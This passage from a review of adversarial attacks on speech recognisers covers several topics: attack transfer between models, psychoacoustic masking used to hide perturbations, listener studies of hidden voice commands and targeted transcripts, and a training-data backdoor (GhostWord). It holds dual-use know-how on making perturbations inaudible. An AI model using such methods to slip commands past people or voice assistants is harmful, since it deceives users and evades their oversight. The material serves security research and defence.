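Testing whether attacks transfer between networks can help decide between these explanations. Attacks that exploit accidents of one network's weights should not transfer to another network, while attacks that exploit shared predictive patterns should. Superposition can produce either result. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks on made-up data and found that only 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were uncorrelated, compared with 33% when the inputs were correlated in pairs. A stronger pattern of correlations forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement of directions, and 98% of attacks transferred.

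For speech, the early evidence favoured accidents. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, describe targeted attacks as systematically non-transferable between recognisers up to that time. They found a marked change with self-supervised models, which first learn from recordings without transcripts, typically by predicting hidden parts of the sound, and then learn to transcribe. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*, conclude that such models are uniquely affected by transfer. *Watch What You Pretrain For*, the earlier preprint of this work, reports these rates of targeted success:

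| Recognisers given the perturbations | Success |
|---|---|
| Six self-supervised recognisers | 50–81% |
| Two pretrained on other data | about 20% |
| Four without self-supervised training | 6–8% |

Rates above 50% are very hard to explain as accidents. The drop to about 20% suggests that the training recordings matter, which we would expect if recognisers learn the same predictive patterns from them. The drop also fits the superposition account, since the same data could give different networks similar arrangements of directions. But self-supervised recognisers often share a design too, with learned first layers that work on the raw waveform, so the six may have more in common than their training recordings.

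A low transfer rate is weaker evidence for accidents than it seems, because two recognisers might share many weaknesses even though an exact sentence seldom transfers between them. If each of the 50 characters in a target sentence transfers independently with a probability of 95%, the whole sentence comes out exactly right only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of the time. *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Abdullah et al., 2022) examines each stage of a recogniser and identifies six factors that affect targeted transfer, including the type of input, the use of MFCCs and recurrent layers, the type of output, and the sizes of the vocabulary and the output sequence.

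### Transfer to fine-tuned copies

Companies often fine-tune a public recogniser on their own recordings and keep the new weights private. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether keeping the weights private protects the fine-tuned model. They fine-tuned four public models, two of them versions of Whisper, for Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then made untargeted perturbations with an SNR of at least 27 dB, using only the public model and none of the private model's output.

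| Averages over four models and three languages | WER, unaltered | WER, perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 24.5% | 136% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4% | 92.6% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3% | 42.8% |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9% | 27.8% |

Fine-tuning on more data helped very little. Nafez and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on Polish parliamentary speech. Increasing the recordings from 30 to 1,000 hours lowered the WER under attack by 4 to 5 percentage points, to about 82%. They call the vulnerability fundamental.

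These numbers matter for security, but they are weak evidence for any one explanation over the others, because a fine-tuned model starts from the public model's weights. In the linear example, further training on speech does not change w_f, so the copy inherits even accidental weaknesses. It would also inherit predictive patterns and overlapping directions. A better test would use two recognisers of the same design, trained on the same recordings from different random starts. Soomro and colleagues' second classifier provided a comparison of this kind, and few of the free-search sounds transferred to it, but perturbations of real speech may behave differently from sounds made from noise.

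Nafez and colleagues propose a defence that trains the private model on perturbations made for the public model, and on others made with a mixture of both models' gradients. It also penalises the private model if its internal representation of a perturbed recording moves away from the public model's representation of the clean one. An attacker who knows the method can apply it to another copy of the public model, using different recordings, and make perturbations for that copy instead. These perturbations raised WER to between 37% and 49% in tests on three models in Polish and Portuguese.

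When the defence used only the public model's perturbations, the same kind of attack raised WER to between 49% and 63%. Training had made the models largely resistant to perturbations in the directions that worked on the public model, but two copies trained by the same method were still vulnerable in some of the same other directions. A common starting point and procedure seem to be enough to produce these shared weaknesses, even when the recordings differ.

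### Where the explanations overlap

Much of the disagreement is about emphasis. Stevinson and colleagues expect perturbations that exploit superposition to generally lie off the manifold, because natural inputs do not activate properties in the necessary combinations. Gorton and Lewis also use superposition to explain the relabelling result. They think a perturbation activates a mixture of properties useful for the task, and a new network can learn from that mixture. The predictive-pattern account conflicts only with the claim that all adversarial changes are accidents.

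The balance probably depends on how someone makes the input. A search from noise seems to find mostly accidents of one network's weights. The perturbations that transferred between self-supervised recognisers must use something the recognisers share, but we cannot tell from the success rates which patterns in the sound are involved, or whether those patterns would still predict words in new recordings.

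Several other results have no good explanation yet. Gorton and Lewis found that adversarially trained toy networks resisted attacks better than expected from their amount of superposition. In some of Bereska and colleagues' classifiers, mild adversarial training raised the number of properties, while stronger training lowered it below its original level. In speech, Whisper made far more errors than wav2vec 2.0 when Prescott and colleagues fitted perturbations to each model, but the perturbations that Xie and colleagues made for other recognisers hardly affected Whisper-small. A shared pattern that predicts words well should be useful to Whisper too, unless its mel spectrogram removes the pattern or its much larger and more varied training set makes the pattern unreliable.

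## How is the audibility of a perturbation measured and reduced?

Norms and the SNR do not depend on when a change happens or at what frequency. Suppose a recording contains a loud vowel followed by a silent pause, and someone adds a soft 1,000 Hz tone that lasts a tenth of a second. Moving the tone from the vowel to the pause does not change either norm or the SNR, but a listener who missed it during the vowel may well hear it in the pause.

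These measures can also exaggerate a change. Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* that delaying speech by a few milliseconds can produce a very large mean squared error (the squared L2 norm divided by the number of samples) but has almost no effect on how well people understand the words.

### Computing a masking threshold

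The vowel hides the tone by simultaneous masking, the kind that occurs while both sounds are playing. The masking threshold is the level below which the softer sound becomes inaudible. It varies with time and frequency, and Qin and colleagues compute it as follows.

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (128 milliseconds) and measure the level of each frequency in decibels, on a scale that puts the loudest component at 96 dB.
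2. Find the maskers. These are peaks in the spectrum that people could hear in silence and that are the strongest within half a Bark on either side. The Bark scale divides the range of hearing into 24 bands, and sounds within one band interfere strongly with each other.
3. Calculate how much each masker hides at its own frequency and at neighbouring ones.
4. Add up the energies of all these individual thresholds and of the threshold in quiet, the faintest level that people can hear at that frequency in silence.

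For step 3, a masker with level P at position b on the Bark scale hides sounds at its own frequency up to the level

T = P − 6.025 − 0.275 · b

The masking threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark towards frequencies lower than the masker's. It falls more gently towards higher frequencies when the masker's level, P, is above 40 dB, by 27 − 0.37 · (P − 40) dB per Bark. Low sounds therefore hide higher ones better than high sounds hide lower ones.

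Suppose the vowel has a component of 80 dB at 1,000 Hz, which is at about 8.5 on the Bark scale. Ignoring the vowel's other components, the formulas give these thresholds for an added tone:

| Frequency of the added tone | Threshold during the vowel | Threshold in the silent pause |
|---|---|---|
| 850 Hz (one Bark lower) | 44.6 dB | 4.0 dB |
| 1,000 Hz | 71.6 dB | 3.4 dB |
| 1,165 Hz (one Bark higher) | 59.4 dB | 2.8 dB |

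A 1,000 Hz tone at 50 dB is more than 20 dB below the threshold during the vowel and more than 45 dB above it in the pause. The two thresholds differ by 68 dB, so the vowel can hide a tone with more than six million times the energy of the faintest one audible in the pause. Real pauses contain some background noise, which reduces the difference. The calculation also assumes a playback volume by fixing the loudest component at 96 dB, so a listener who turns the volume up may hear sounds that it counts as inaudible.

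### A loss that penalises only the excess

Qin and colleagues built this threshold into a search for perturbations that produce a chosen transcript t. They minimised

ℓ(x, δ, t) = ℓ_net(x + δ, t) + α · ℓ_θ(x, δ)

where ℓ_net measures how far the recogniser is from producing t, and α sets the weight of the audibility term. That term is, for each window,

ℓ_θ(x, δ) = the average over all frequencies k of max(p_δ(k) − θ_x(k), 0)

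Here p_δ(k) is the level of the perturbation at frequency k and θ_x(k) is the masking threshold of the original recording. With a threshold of 71.6 dB, a component at 75 dB contributes 3.4 to the sum, while components at 60 dB and 10 dB contribute nothing. The search can therefore add energy below the threshold without penalty, whereas Carlini and Wagner's objective penalised energy everywhere.

Minimising both terms from the start did not work well, because a large perturbation is hard to bring under the threshold while the search is still fitting it to the recogniser. Qin and colleagues therefore divided the search into two stages. In the first, they set α to zero and found a perturbation with a small peak that produced the transcript t, much as Carlini and Wagner did. In the second, they removed the limit on the peak and added the audibility term, raising α while the recogniser still returned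 t and lowering it when the attack failed.

The method was tested on Lingvo, an encoder-decoder recogniser, with 1,000 LibriSpeech recordings and target sentences of about the same length as the originals. Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 perturbed recordings as exactly the chosen sentences, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without error.

Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people online and gave each of them 20 questions of one type. They excluded three people who failed questions with obvious answers.

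| | Unaltered recording | Carlini and Wagner's method | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners heard some background noise | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Listeners judged the sound identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Listeners picked the original as the more natural of the two | 50% (chance) | 82% | 66% |

Masking made the perturbations much harder to notice. The difference between 19% and 23% in the first row was not statistically significant, and that row matters most to an attacker because victims rarely have the original for comparison. But people who did have the original picked it two thirds of the time, so "imperceptible" in the paper's title is slightly too strong.

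Masking helped much less when the perturbation also had to survive echoes. Qin and colleagues made a second set of perturbed recordings for simulated rooms, where about half still produced the full target sentence. Listeners heard noise in 83% of the perturbed recordings, compared with 6% of the unaltered recordings in that test and 100% of echo-resistant recordings made without masking.

### Scaling the gradient instead

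Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) used masking differently in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. They attacked a recogniser built with Kaldi, an open-source toolkit. The recogniser's neural network estimates which part of which speech sound is present in each frame, and a separate search through a dictionary and grammar finds the most likely words.

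The attack took its hearing thresholds from MP3, an audio format that saves space by discarding sounds people can't hear. At each step it calculated how many decibels were left between the perturbation and the threshold at every time and frequency, and multiplied the gradient by a number between 0 and 1 that grew with this margin. The perturbation therefore grew mainly where it was still below the threshold. A setting λ allowed it to exceed the threshold by a given number of decibels. The attack also timed the target words to fit the recording as well as possible, which made it more successful and quieter.

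The next table gives their results for speech after 500 steps. The SNR values cover only successful attacks.

| Allowed excess λ | WER against the attacker's text | Average excess over the threshold | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds used | 2.14% | 10.11 dB | 15.88 dB |
| 40 dB | 11.07% | 6.53 dB | 17.93 dB |
| 20 dB | 36.43% | 5.49 dB | 21.76 dB |
| 0 dB | 138.21% | 3.05 dB | 19.38 dB |

Tighter limits made the attack harder, although longer searches usually succeeded even with λ at 0. The last two rows give different answers about which perturbations are less noticeable. Those with λ at 20 dB have a better SNR, but those with λ at 0 exceed the threshold by less. When people rated sound quality from 0 to 100, λ = 0 had the highest average of the three settings, although only its advantage over λ = 40 was statistically significant. The ratings are therefore weak evidence for the masking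 measure over SNR.

The test used speech, music and birdsong. The 27 listeners whose answers counted almost always gave the unaltered original 100 points. They rated the perturbed versions lower, and those made without thresholds lowest. For one birdsong recording, many listeners gave the masked versions more than 80 points. It is easier to hide a transcript in music and birdsong because they contain no words that the perturbation has to cover up.

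### How far do decibel limits agree with listeners?

*On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) tested the measure Carlini and Wagner had used, the peak of the perturbation relative to the peak of the recording. Earlier work treated values below −32 dB as acceptable. Vadillo and Santana attacked a classifier of short commands with perturbations that were each designed to work on any recording of one word. For every word, the average was below −40 dB and about 90% or more of the recordings met the −32 dB limit.

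Eighteen people then took an ABX test. In each trial they heard a clean clip and its perturbed version, labelled A and B in either order, and then a clip X that was one of the two. They had to say whether X was A or B. Someone who hears no difference will be right half the time.

| Loudness of the original clip | Correct answers, out of 36 trials |
|---|---|
| Quiet | 97.2% |
| Medium | 91.7% |
| Loud | 55.6% |

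People easily heard most of the perturbations in quiet and medium clips, although these would be acceptable by the usual limit. The same perturbation is larger relative to a quieter recording, so some of the quiet clips may have been among the few whose perturbations exceeded the −32 dB limit, but this is less likely to explain the result for the medium clips. For loud clips, the 95% confidence interval runs from 38% to 72%, so people may still have had a modest ability to hear the difference.

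Vadillo and Santana found the likely reason by measuring each clip in two parts. They defined the spoken part as the continuous stretch that holds 95% of the energy, and treated the rest as background. In the spoken part, the perturbation was below −32 dB in almost every clip. In the background, its average level was above −32 dB in most clips and above −20 dB in about half. Measuring the peak over the whole clip hides this difference because the recording's peak almost always falls within the word.

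Their experiment does not show that all adversarial perturbations are audible. A perturbation that has to work on many recordings needs to be larger than one fitted to a single recording, and they describe their single-recording perturbations as undoubtedly imperceptible. The audible perturbations did not stop people from understanding the commands. Listeners identified about 94% of all clips correctly and made fewer mistakes on the perturbed clips than on the clean ones.

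A much larger test on music gave a similar result. Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*, collected similarity ratings from 200 volunteers for 18,000 pairs of original and altered clips. SNR correlated with these ratings at only 0.18, and the best existing measure at 0.35. But the alterations were generic rather than produced by a gradient search, and they included changes of pitch and speed. Playing a song slightly faster greatly lowers its SNR, although it is still obviously the same song, so SNR would probably correlate better with the ratings if the only alteration were added noise.

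### Why the computed thresholds are too generous

Schwarzer and colleagues found that a perturbation can stay below the thresholds and still be audible, so the thresholds are not exact. They attacked denoisers, networks that remove background noise from speech, and compared five ways to limit the perturbation on one recording. Qin and colleagues' thresholds, enforced without any safety margin, gave the most audible artefacts. Lowering the thresholds by 8 dB still left crackling that Schwarzer and colleagues could hear, while lowering them by 12 or 16 dB removed it.

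One reason may be that the threshold applies to each frequency separately. In Qin and colleagues' version, the measured frequencies are 7.8 Hz apart, so one Bark around 1,000 Hz contains about 20 of them. By the formulas above, a perturbation that reached the limit at all 20 would have about eight times the energy allowed for a single component at 1,000 Hz, or roughly as much as the vowel component meant to hide it.

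The long windows may also contribute. The calculation gives a single threshold for each 128-millisecond window, so if a vowel ends halfway through, the same threshold applies to the quiet half. Schwarzer and colleagues used windows a quarter as long and modelled masking over time. A loud sound hides softer ones that come shortly before or after it, up to 20 milliseconds before and 100 milliseconds after in their model. Accounting for this allowed a louder perturbation near loud sounds, so they could lower the thresholds elsewhere without weakening the attack. They also clipped every component to its limit after each step, whereas a penalty in the loss can leave some components above their limits.

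With thresholds 16 dB lower, 15 audio and multimedia researchers answered an average of 59% of ABX trials correctly. This was not significantly above chance, although results varied considerably between people and clips. The perturbations still made the denoisers turn speech that the researchers could mostly understand into sound in which they recognised almost no words.

### What PESQ, STOI and opinion scores can show

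Listening tests are slow and expensive, so researchers often report automatic scores. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) passes a degraded recording and its clean original through a model of hearing and predicts how people would rate the quality. Engineers developed it for telephone networks and speech compression. It is a poor measure of whether listeners understand the words, since speech can be unpleasantly noisy but still intelligible. A high score also does not prove that a change is inaudible.

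STOI (Short-Time Objective Intelligibility) is meant to predict how many words people would understand. It splits the original and perturbed recordings into frequency bands and compares how the energy in each band rises and falls over stretches of about 0.4 seconds. Close agreement gives a high score. STOI does not measure how noticeable a perturbation is, so a recording with an obvious hiss can still score high.

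Both scores can be very misleading when a search optimises them. Schwarzer and colleagues tried to make a denoiser turn a recording of one sentence into audio of another. They searched for a perturbation that raised the STOI between the output and the target sentence and lowered it between the output and the original speech. The STOI with the target rose above 0.5 for some outputs, which suggested that the attack had worked, but listeners could make out at most "a faint robotic hint" of the target.

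When the search only had to lower the STOI with the original speech, the outputs were unintelligible. A low STOI was therefore good evidence that people would not understand the speech, but a high STOI did not reliably show that they would. This makes sense if STOI measures only some of what people need to understand speech. Speech is unintelligible without the rise and fall of energy in each band, but a rough copy of that pattern is not enough to make a sound intelligible. A search for a high STOI finds sounds that score well but lack the other features people need, just as a search for a high word score finds noise that a classifier labels "yes".

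Replacing STOI with a neural network did not solve the problem. Schwarzer and colleagues tried Whisper's word error rate and two networks trained to predict quality ratings as search objectives, and the search led the denoiser to output adversarial noise against those networks. The same measures worked reasonably well when they were not the search objective.

A mean opinion score is the average of listeners' ratings of a sound, usually from 1 for bad to 5 for excellent. It measures how good the sound seems, so it cannot replace an ABX test of whether people notice a change or a transcription test of whether they understand the words.

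Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, rely on such scores because they want usable audio rather than an inaudible change. They attack speech tokenisers, networks that convert speech into the internal representations that recognisers and voice assistants work from. Their loss combines a masking term like Qin and colleagues' with one that pushes the representations away from those of the clean speech. At an SNR of about 16 dB, their perturbations raised the average WER of nine recognisers on one English collection from 2.5% to 61.3%, though two of the nine were used to create the perturbations. Slightly louder white noise raised the average to only 3.4%.

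Twenty listeners compared the perturbed recordings with the originals and rated them from 0 to 5. The average was 3.01 for sound quality and 4.32 for how well the spoken content matched, so people heard the noise but could still follow the words. Zhang and colleagues compare the noise to that of a café or a street. They treat a quality score above 3 as acceptable, but the margin of error is 0.28, so the true average could be above or below 3. Their result also shows that a method described as having a "psychoacoustic constraint" can still produce a perturbation that anyone can hear if the weight on its masking term is low enough.

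### Hidden sounds and speech-like sounds

The objectives of these masking methods, like Carlini and Wagner's, have no term that makes a perturbation resemble speech. A perturbation can therefore be inaudible within a recording and still sound like noise when played alone.

In one example from Schönherr and colleagues, a perturbed recording about the cost of a Disney project made the recogniser output "I am a space invader coming for you." They asked 22 people to transcribe original recordings, perturbed recordings and, without telling them, some perturbations played alone. The listeners' word error rate was 12.59% on the originals and 12.61% on the perturbed recordings, so the hidden command did not affect what they understood. When they heard a perturbation alone, none of them recognised any speech or wrote down any words.

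The masking threshold is higher where the recording is louder, so these perturbations may have had some of the rhythm of the original sentence, but not enough for anyone to hear words. In contrast, a person quietly reading the attacker's sentence in the background would sound entirely like speech and be easy to notice.

Masking doesn't work for a fooling input because there is no original recording to mask it. The listener hears the whole sound, and the only way to find out whether it contains anything like a word is to ask people what they hear.

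## Do listeners hear any speech in these inputs?

Carlini and colleagues paid online listeners to write down what they heard in the hidden voice commands of 2016. Four of the researchers judged whether each answer meant the same as the phrase. When a person had spoken the phrase normally, 74% of answers matched in meaning. For the commands built from Sphinx's own constants, only one of 377 answers matched, which they rounded to 0%. Three quarters of these answers shared no words with the phrase.

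In a second test, Carlini and colleagues put a hidden command between two normally spoken phrases. Only 24% of listeners tried to transcribe the middle part, and the researchers concluded that most people did not take it for speech. That does not follow, because people may also leave a gap where they hear a voice but can't make out the words.

The researchers' own impressions were not reliable either. They thought a "call 911" clip made by the cruder method was unintelligible, but listeners understood it 94% of the time, compared with 87% for the normal recording. Anyone who already knows the words in a garbled clip can easily hear them, so the opposite error is also common.

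### Five experiments with a choice of answers

The claim that nobody understood the best hidden commands was based on free transcription, in which people write down what they hear without options to choose from. Lepori and Firestone suspected that this test was too hard to reveal partial understanding. They made new clips with the original code but left out the step that adapts a clip for a loudspeaker, to keep the clips as hard to understand as possible. They recruited 100 people online for each of five experiments and registered the designs, analyses and exclusion rules in advance.

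| Task | Correct answers (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| Choose which of two clips contains English, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Say whether a single clip contains English | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, with the options hidden until the clip has played once | 67.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% |

The first two experiments used 54 familiar phrases, such as "laughter is the best medicine". The next two used the 20 phrases that listeners had classified best in the second experiment, with the last word removed. After "It is no use crying over spilled", for example, a listener might have to choose between "milk" and "medicine".

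Other groups tried to transcribe a sample of the clips. After one play, they transcribed 0.6% correctly, compared with 97% of ordinary synthetic speech. With unlimited replays, people transcribed none correctly, compared with 99.1% of the synthetic speech. The new clips were therefore about as hard to transcribe as the originals.

The 70.6% may be a little high. The first experiment kept only 56 of its 100 people, because the others failed attention or equipment checks or did not finish. A repeat with clearer reminders kept 73 people, who scored 63.8%. Another group heard the five clips published by Carlini and colleagues and scored 68.9%, so the result does not depend on the new clips.

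### Why people choose better than they transcribe

A listener has to catch nearly all of a phrase to transcribe it, but may need only one or two words to choose how it ends. If a listener has a 10% chance of catching each word in a six-word phrase, the chance of catching all six is one in a million, but the chance of catching at least one is about 47%.

People also tend not to report weak impressions when they can write anything or nothing. A forced choice makes them use those impressions. Lepori and Firestone compare these listeners with patients whose visual cortex is damaged. Some of those patients can't describe a line in front of them, but answer correctly when they have to say whether it is horizontal or vertical.

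Even among forced choices, the task affects the score. Suppose every clip gives the listener an impression of how much it resembles speech. These impressions vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and are higher by d on average for forward clips than for reversed ones. The best possible scores are then

single clips: Φ(d/2)

pairs of clips: Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed number is less than z standard deviations above its mean. The score for pairs is higher because the listener can compare the two impressions directly. A score of 62.2% on single clips corresponds to a d of about 0.62, which predicts 67% for pairs. The three scores for pairs were 63.8%, 68.9% and 70.6%, so people probably heard about as much in both tasks.

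### Hints and partial guesses

The first two experiments do not show that anyone understood a word. Natural sounds tend to start sharply and fade slowly, and playing them backwards reverses this, so listeners might have based their answers on that difference alone. The later experiments required some knowledge of the content, but the answers on the screen could have served as hints. Someone who sees "medicine" may think of the proverb and then hear it when they replay the clip.

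The fourth experiment tested this by showing the options only after the clip had played once. On trials where people answered without replaying the clip, they were right 69.8% of the time, so hints probably do not explain the whole effect. However, people chose when to replay, and may have done so mostly for the harder clips.

In the fifth experiment, each clip contained one of 110 possible sums of the form "six minus two". A listener who caught only "minus" could usually be right by guessing the smaller of the two answers offered. Lepori and Firestone therefore looked separately at the trials where this strategy gives the wrong answer, such as "nine minus zero" with the options 9 and 4. People still got 67.8% of these right.

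They conclude that people must have understood all or nearly all of each sum. "Nearly all" is the safer reading, because hearing the two numbers is often enough. Someone who hears "six" and "two" but not the word between them knows that the answer is 4 or 8, and usually only one of these is on the screen.

### What scores above chance leave open

People who score 64.6% are still far from understanding most of the sums. If they either knew an answer or guessed blindly, they knew it in 2 × 64.6 − 100, or about 29%, of the trials. The same calculation gives about 35% for the missing words. It is a simplification, because people can also be unsure of an answer and still do better than a blind guess.

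The listeners also had a lot of help. They were told that a robot had hidden English messages in the clips, and in the last experiment they knew to expect small numbers and "plus" or "minus". Somebody who hears an odd noise from a television has no such warning. But a person who uses a voice assistant knows roughly which commands it accepts, and might become suspicious after catching only "911".

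These clips also target Sphinx, an older recogniser with hand-designed features and no neural network. Each clip follows the phonemes of its phrase one by one, so it is not very surprising that some speech remains. An unconstrained search on a neural network doesn't have to follow a word's phonemes in order, so its results may contain much less speech that people can hear.

The evidence on such sounds is consistent with this. Soomro and colleagues' raters gave most of the free-search sounds very low scores for clarity even though they could see the intended word, and Feather and colleagues' listeners did little better than chance on metamers from the deepest layers. But neither test offered a choice between two words. Nobody seems to have published an experiment like Lepori and Firestone's on fooling inputs to neural recognisers, though one would be easy to run. Until someone does, it is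 safer to say that nobody can transcribe these sounds than that nobody hears any speech in them.

### Does anyone hear the target in a perturbed recording?

People still hear the original speech or music in a perturbed recording. The question is whether they also hear the words the recogniser outputs.

For *Did you hear that?*, 23 people labelled 1,500 of the altered one-word clips without knowing the original or the target. They gave the original word for 89% of the clips, the target for 0.6% and something else for 9.4%. If they had spread their mistakes evenly over the other nine words, they would have given the target for about 1.1%. So the perturbations do not seem to have made people more likely to give the target.

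This test had no unaltered clips for comparison, so the perturbations may not have caused all of the mistakes. *SirenAttack* (2019) describes a similar test with unaltered clips. Listeners recognised 93.5% of the unaltered clips and 92% of the altered ones, and never heard the target. However, 38.5% of them found the altered clips a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy.

CommanderSong, a 2018 attack, hides commands in songs. Its developers recruited 204 online listeners, none of whom recognised any word of a command. When the songs only had to work as files sent directly to the recogniser, between 15% (soft music) and 28% (rock) of listeners noticed something abnormal. When the songs also had to work through a loudspeaker, about 65% did, but many of them blamed the loudspeaker or thought the song sounded like a radio.

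When the developers replaced the song with silence, the result sounded to them quite similar to the spoken command. This is weak evidence because they knew what the command was. They also found that the MFCCs of the altered songs became more like those of the spoken command as they made the attack more resistant to noise. Some searches may therefore move towards real speech when the result has to survive noise, and the music may then keep people from hearing it.

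In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) gave listeners more chances to find the hidden words. They altered four-second clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song so that DeepSpeech would output "hello world", "open the door" or "ok google" even when a loudspeaker or radio played the clips. The changes were large, with signal-to-noise ratios between 0.2 and 13.4 dB.

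For each of the six clips, 25 people listened three times and answered a different question after each play:

1. Did you hear anything abnormal? Between 32% and 56% said yes. One compared the sound to a bad Skype call, and another heard what seemed to be birds in the background.
2. The clip contains a voice. Which words did you hear? Nobody wrote down the target phrase.
3. Which of these eight phrases did it contain? Between 64% and 76% were not sure, and at most 8% chose the right phrase.

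Across all six clips, there were 6 right answers, 40 wrong answers and 104 people who were not sure. Those who chose a phrase were right 13% of the time, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight phrases. This is better evidence that people don't hear the target than a failed transcription, because these listeners had the same kind of help that improved results with the hidden commands. However, it isn't a full forced choice, since most people declined to guess, and 46 answers are too few to rule out a weak ability to hear the target.

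Yakura and Sakuma call their clips "almost unnoticeable", which is hard to reconcile with the answers to the first question. They played only altered clips, so some of the complaints may have been about the music itself, but 56% is still a lot. The experiment does support the claim that people who noticed something did not hear a command in it.

### Unnatural, noticeable and unintelligible

Researchers often report that a sound is unnatural, noticeable or unintelligible as if one of these findings implied the others. A sound is unnatural if people think it is artificial, noticeable if they can tell that something is there or has changed, and unintelligible if they can't make out the words. For example, a person may notice the noise in an altered song and think it comes from a cheap loudspeaker, without hearing any words.

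A listener's failure to transcribe a sound is poor evidence that it isn't speech, because people can notice real speech without understanding it. In *A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026), 16 people watched videos with spoken words added to the soundtrack at different volumes. At a middle volume, they noticed the voice in 69.6% of ratings but understood every word in only 4.3%. At the highest volume, they always noticed it and understood every word in 82.6% of ratings.

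Listener studies on current recognisers have mostly tested how natural and how noticeable the inputs sound. *GhostPrefix* (2026) describes short sounds that change how Whisper and Omnilingual, a recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, process the speech that follows. The search for these sounds started from a phone notification or a car horn and kept the result close to the original. Twenty listeners, who believed they were hearing everyday recordings, rated the naturalness of these sounds between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for real environmental sounds. They rated how unusual or artificial the sounds seemed between 2.8 and 3.4, compared with 1.7 for the real ones.

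*GhostPrefix* takes these ratings to mean that the sounds could plausibly blend into everyday surroundings. That may be true on a noisy street, but people clearly heard a difference. The sounds closest to their templates (SNR 25.1 dB) had the lowest naturalness rating, while those at 12.6 dB had the highest. Nobody asked the listeners whether they heard words.

*GhostWord* (2026) studies a backdoor, a weakness that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. A small change to one spoken word then triggers a wrong output. Twenty people heard 50 altered recordings and tried to pick the altered word from three candidates, or answered "None". They were right 42.4% of the time, compared with 25% if they had guessed evenly among the four answers. Over 1,000 answers, that difference is a clear sign that people often heard something, though *GhostWord* describes the result as only modestly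 above chance. Listeners still rated the word as clear or understandable 94.7% of the time.

The table shows what the main studies measured. A dash means that the study did not ask.

| Study | Unnatural? | Noticeable? | Hidden words understood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | — | 24% tried to transcribe the command | 1 of 377 answers |
| Lepori and Firestone | — | 62–71% correct (chance 50%) | 65–68% correct (chance 50%) |
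| *Did you hear that?* | — | — | 0.6% |
| *SirenAttack* | — | 49% heard noise | none |
| CommanderSong | — | 15–65% | none |
| Yakura and Sakuma | — | 32–56% | none in free answers |
| *GhostPrefix* | 2.4–2.9 out of 5 (real sounds 4.1) | — | — |

Most of these listeners took part online, with their own equipment. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that such panels can't establish that a change is imperceptible, because that would require a soundproof room and controlled headphones. Online panels can only test the weaker claim that a recording sounds plausible. Poor headphones hide faint sounds, so the percentages for noticing a perturbation are more likely to be too low than too high.

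Small panels can also leave it unclear whether listeners were guessing. The 15 audio researchers in Schwarzer and colleagues' test scored 59%, but each judged only 12 pairs of clips, and the 95% lower bound on their average was 47.8%. Lepori and Firestone's listeners scored only slightly higher on single clips, 62.2%, but 83 of them each judged 108 clips, enough to show that they were not guessing.

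## How do adversarial changes differ from noise, accents and other natural variation?

A recording of a sentence changes when a different person says it, the speaker hurries, or the microphone moves across the room. Each of these physical causes affects many audio samples together. In a simple model of the vocal tract, a tube 17.5 cm long resonates at about 500, 1,500 and 2,500 Hz. Shortening it to 14 cm raises all three resonances by a quarter, to 625, 1,875 and 3,125 Hz. Changing only the tube's length therefore shifts energy across the whole spectrum in a fixed pattern.

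A room works in a similar way. The microphone picks up the voice directly and then again as echoes, so each recorded sample is a weighted sum of earlier ones:

y(n) = h₀x(n) + h₁x(n−1) + h₂x(n−2) + …

The weights h depend on the walls and on the positions of the speaker and microphone, and they stay the same until something moves. A microphone or telephone line strengthens some frequencies and weakens others throughout the recording. An accent changes certain speech sounds in much the same way whenever they occur.

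Unlike accents and echoes, background hiss can have samples that are nearly independent of one another, as an adversarial perturbation can. But hiss, accents and echoes would all be the same whichever recogniser received them. A search calculates the perturbation δ from one recogniser's weights, which is why random noise of the same size does much less damage.

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) built *Speech Robust Bench*, a set of 114 difficult conditions for testing recognisers. They used real recordings of accents, meetings and dinner parties, added recorded noise to clean speech, and simulated rooms with the sum above. They published most of these recordings for anyone to use, but left out the adversarial ones, which have to be computed separately for each recogniser.

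### How many errors does natural variation cause?

*Mind the Accent Gap* (2026) reports these average word error rates for recent recognisers on British-accented speech:

| Condition | WER |
|---|---|
| Clean | 6.0% |
| Echoes | 9.8% |
| Background noise | 11.8% |
| Telephone line | 12.9% |
| Overlapping speech | 20.0% |
| Several conditions at once | 28.6% |

In *PAREDA* (2026), speeding up recordings raised the error rate of a Whisper service from about 18% to 26% for Australian speakers and from 10% to 15% for Indian speakers. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) compares fourteen English accents and finds a large gap between the best and worst recognised accents, even for recognisers with good average performance.

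The worst natural conditions cause as many errors as an attack. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) reports WERs of 38.7% to 94.9% for current dictation systems tested with a distant microphone and several people talking in the background. Most of the errors were missing words. Anyone can hear that such a recording is difficult. By contrast, the optimised change that raised Whisper's WER to 38% in Prescott and colleagues' test had a peak only one thousandth as high as the recording's.

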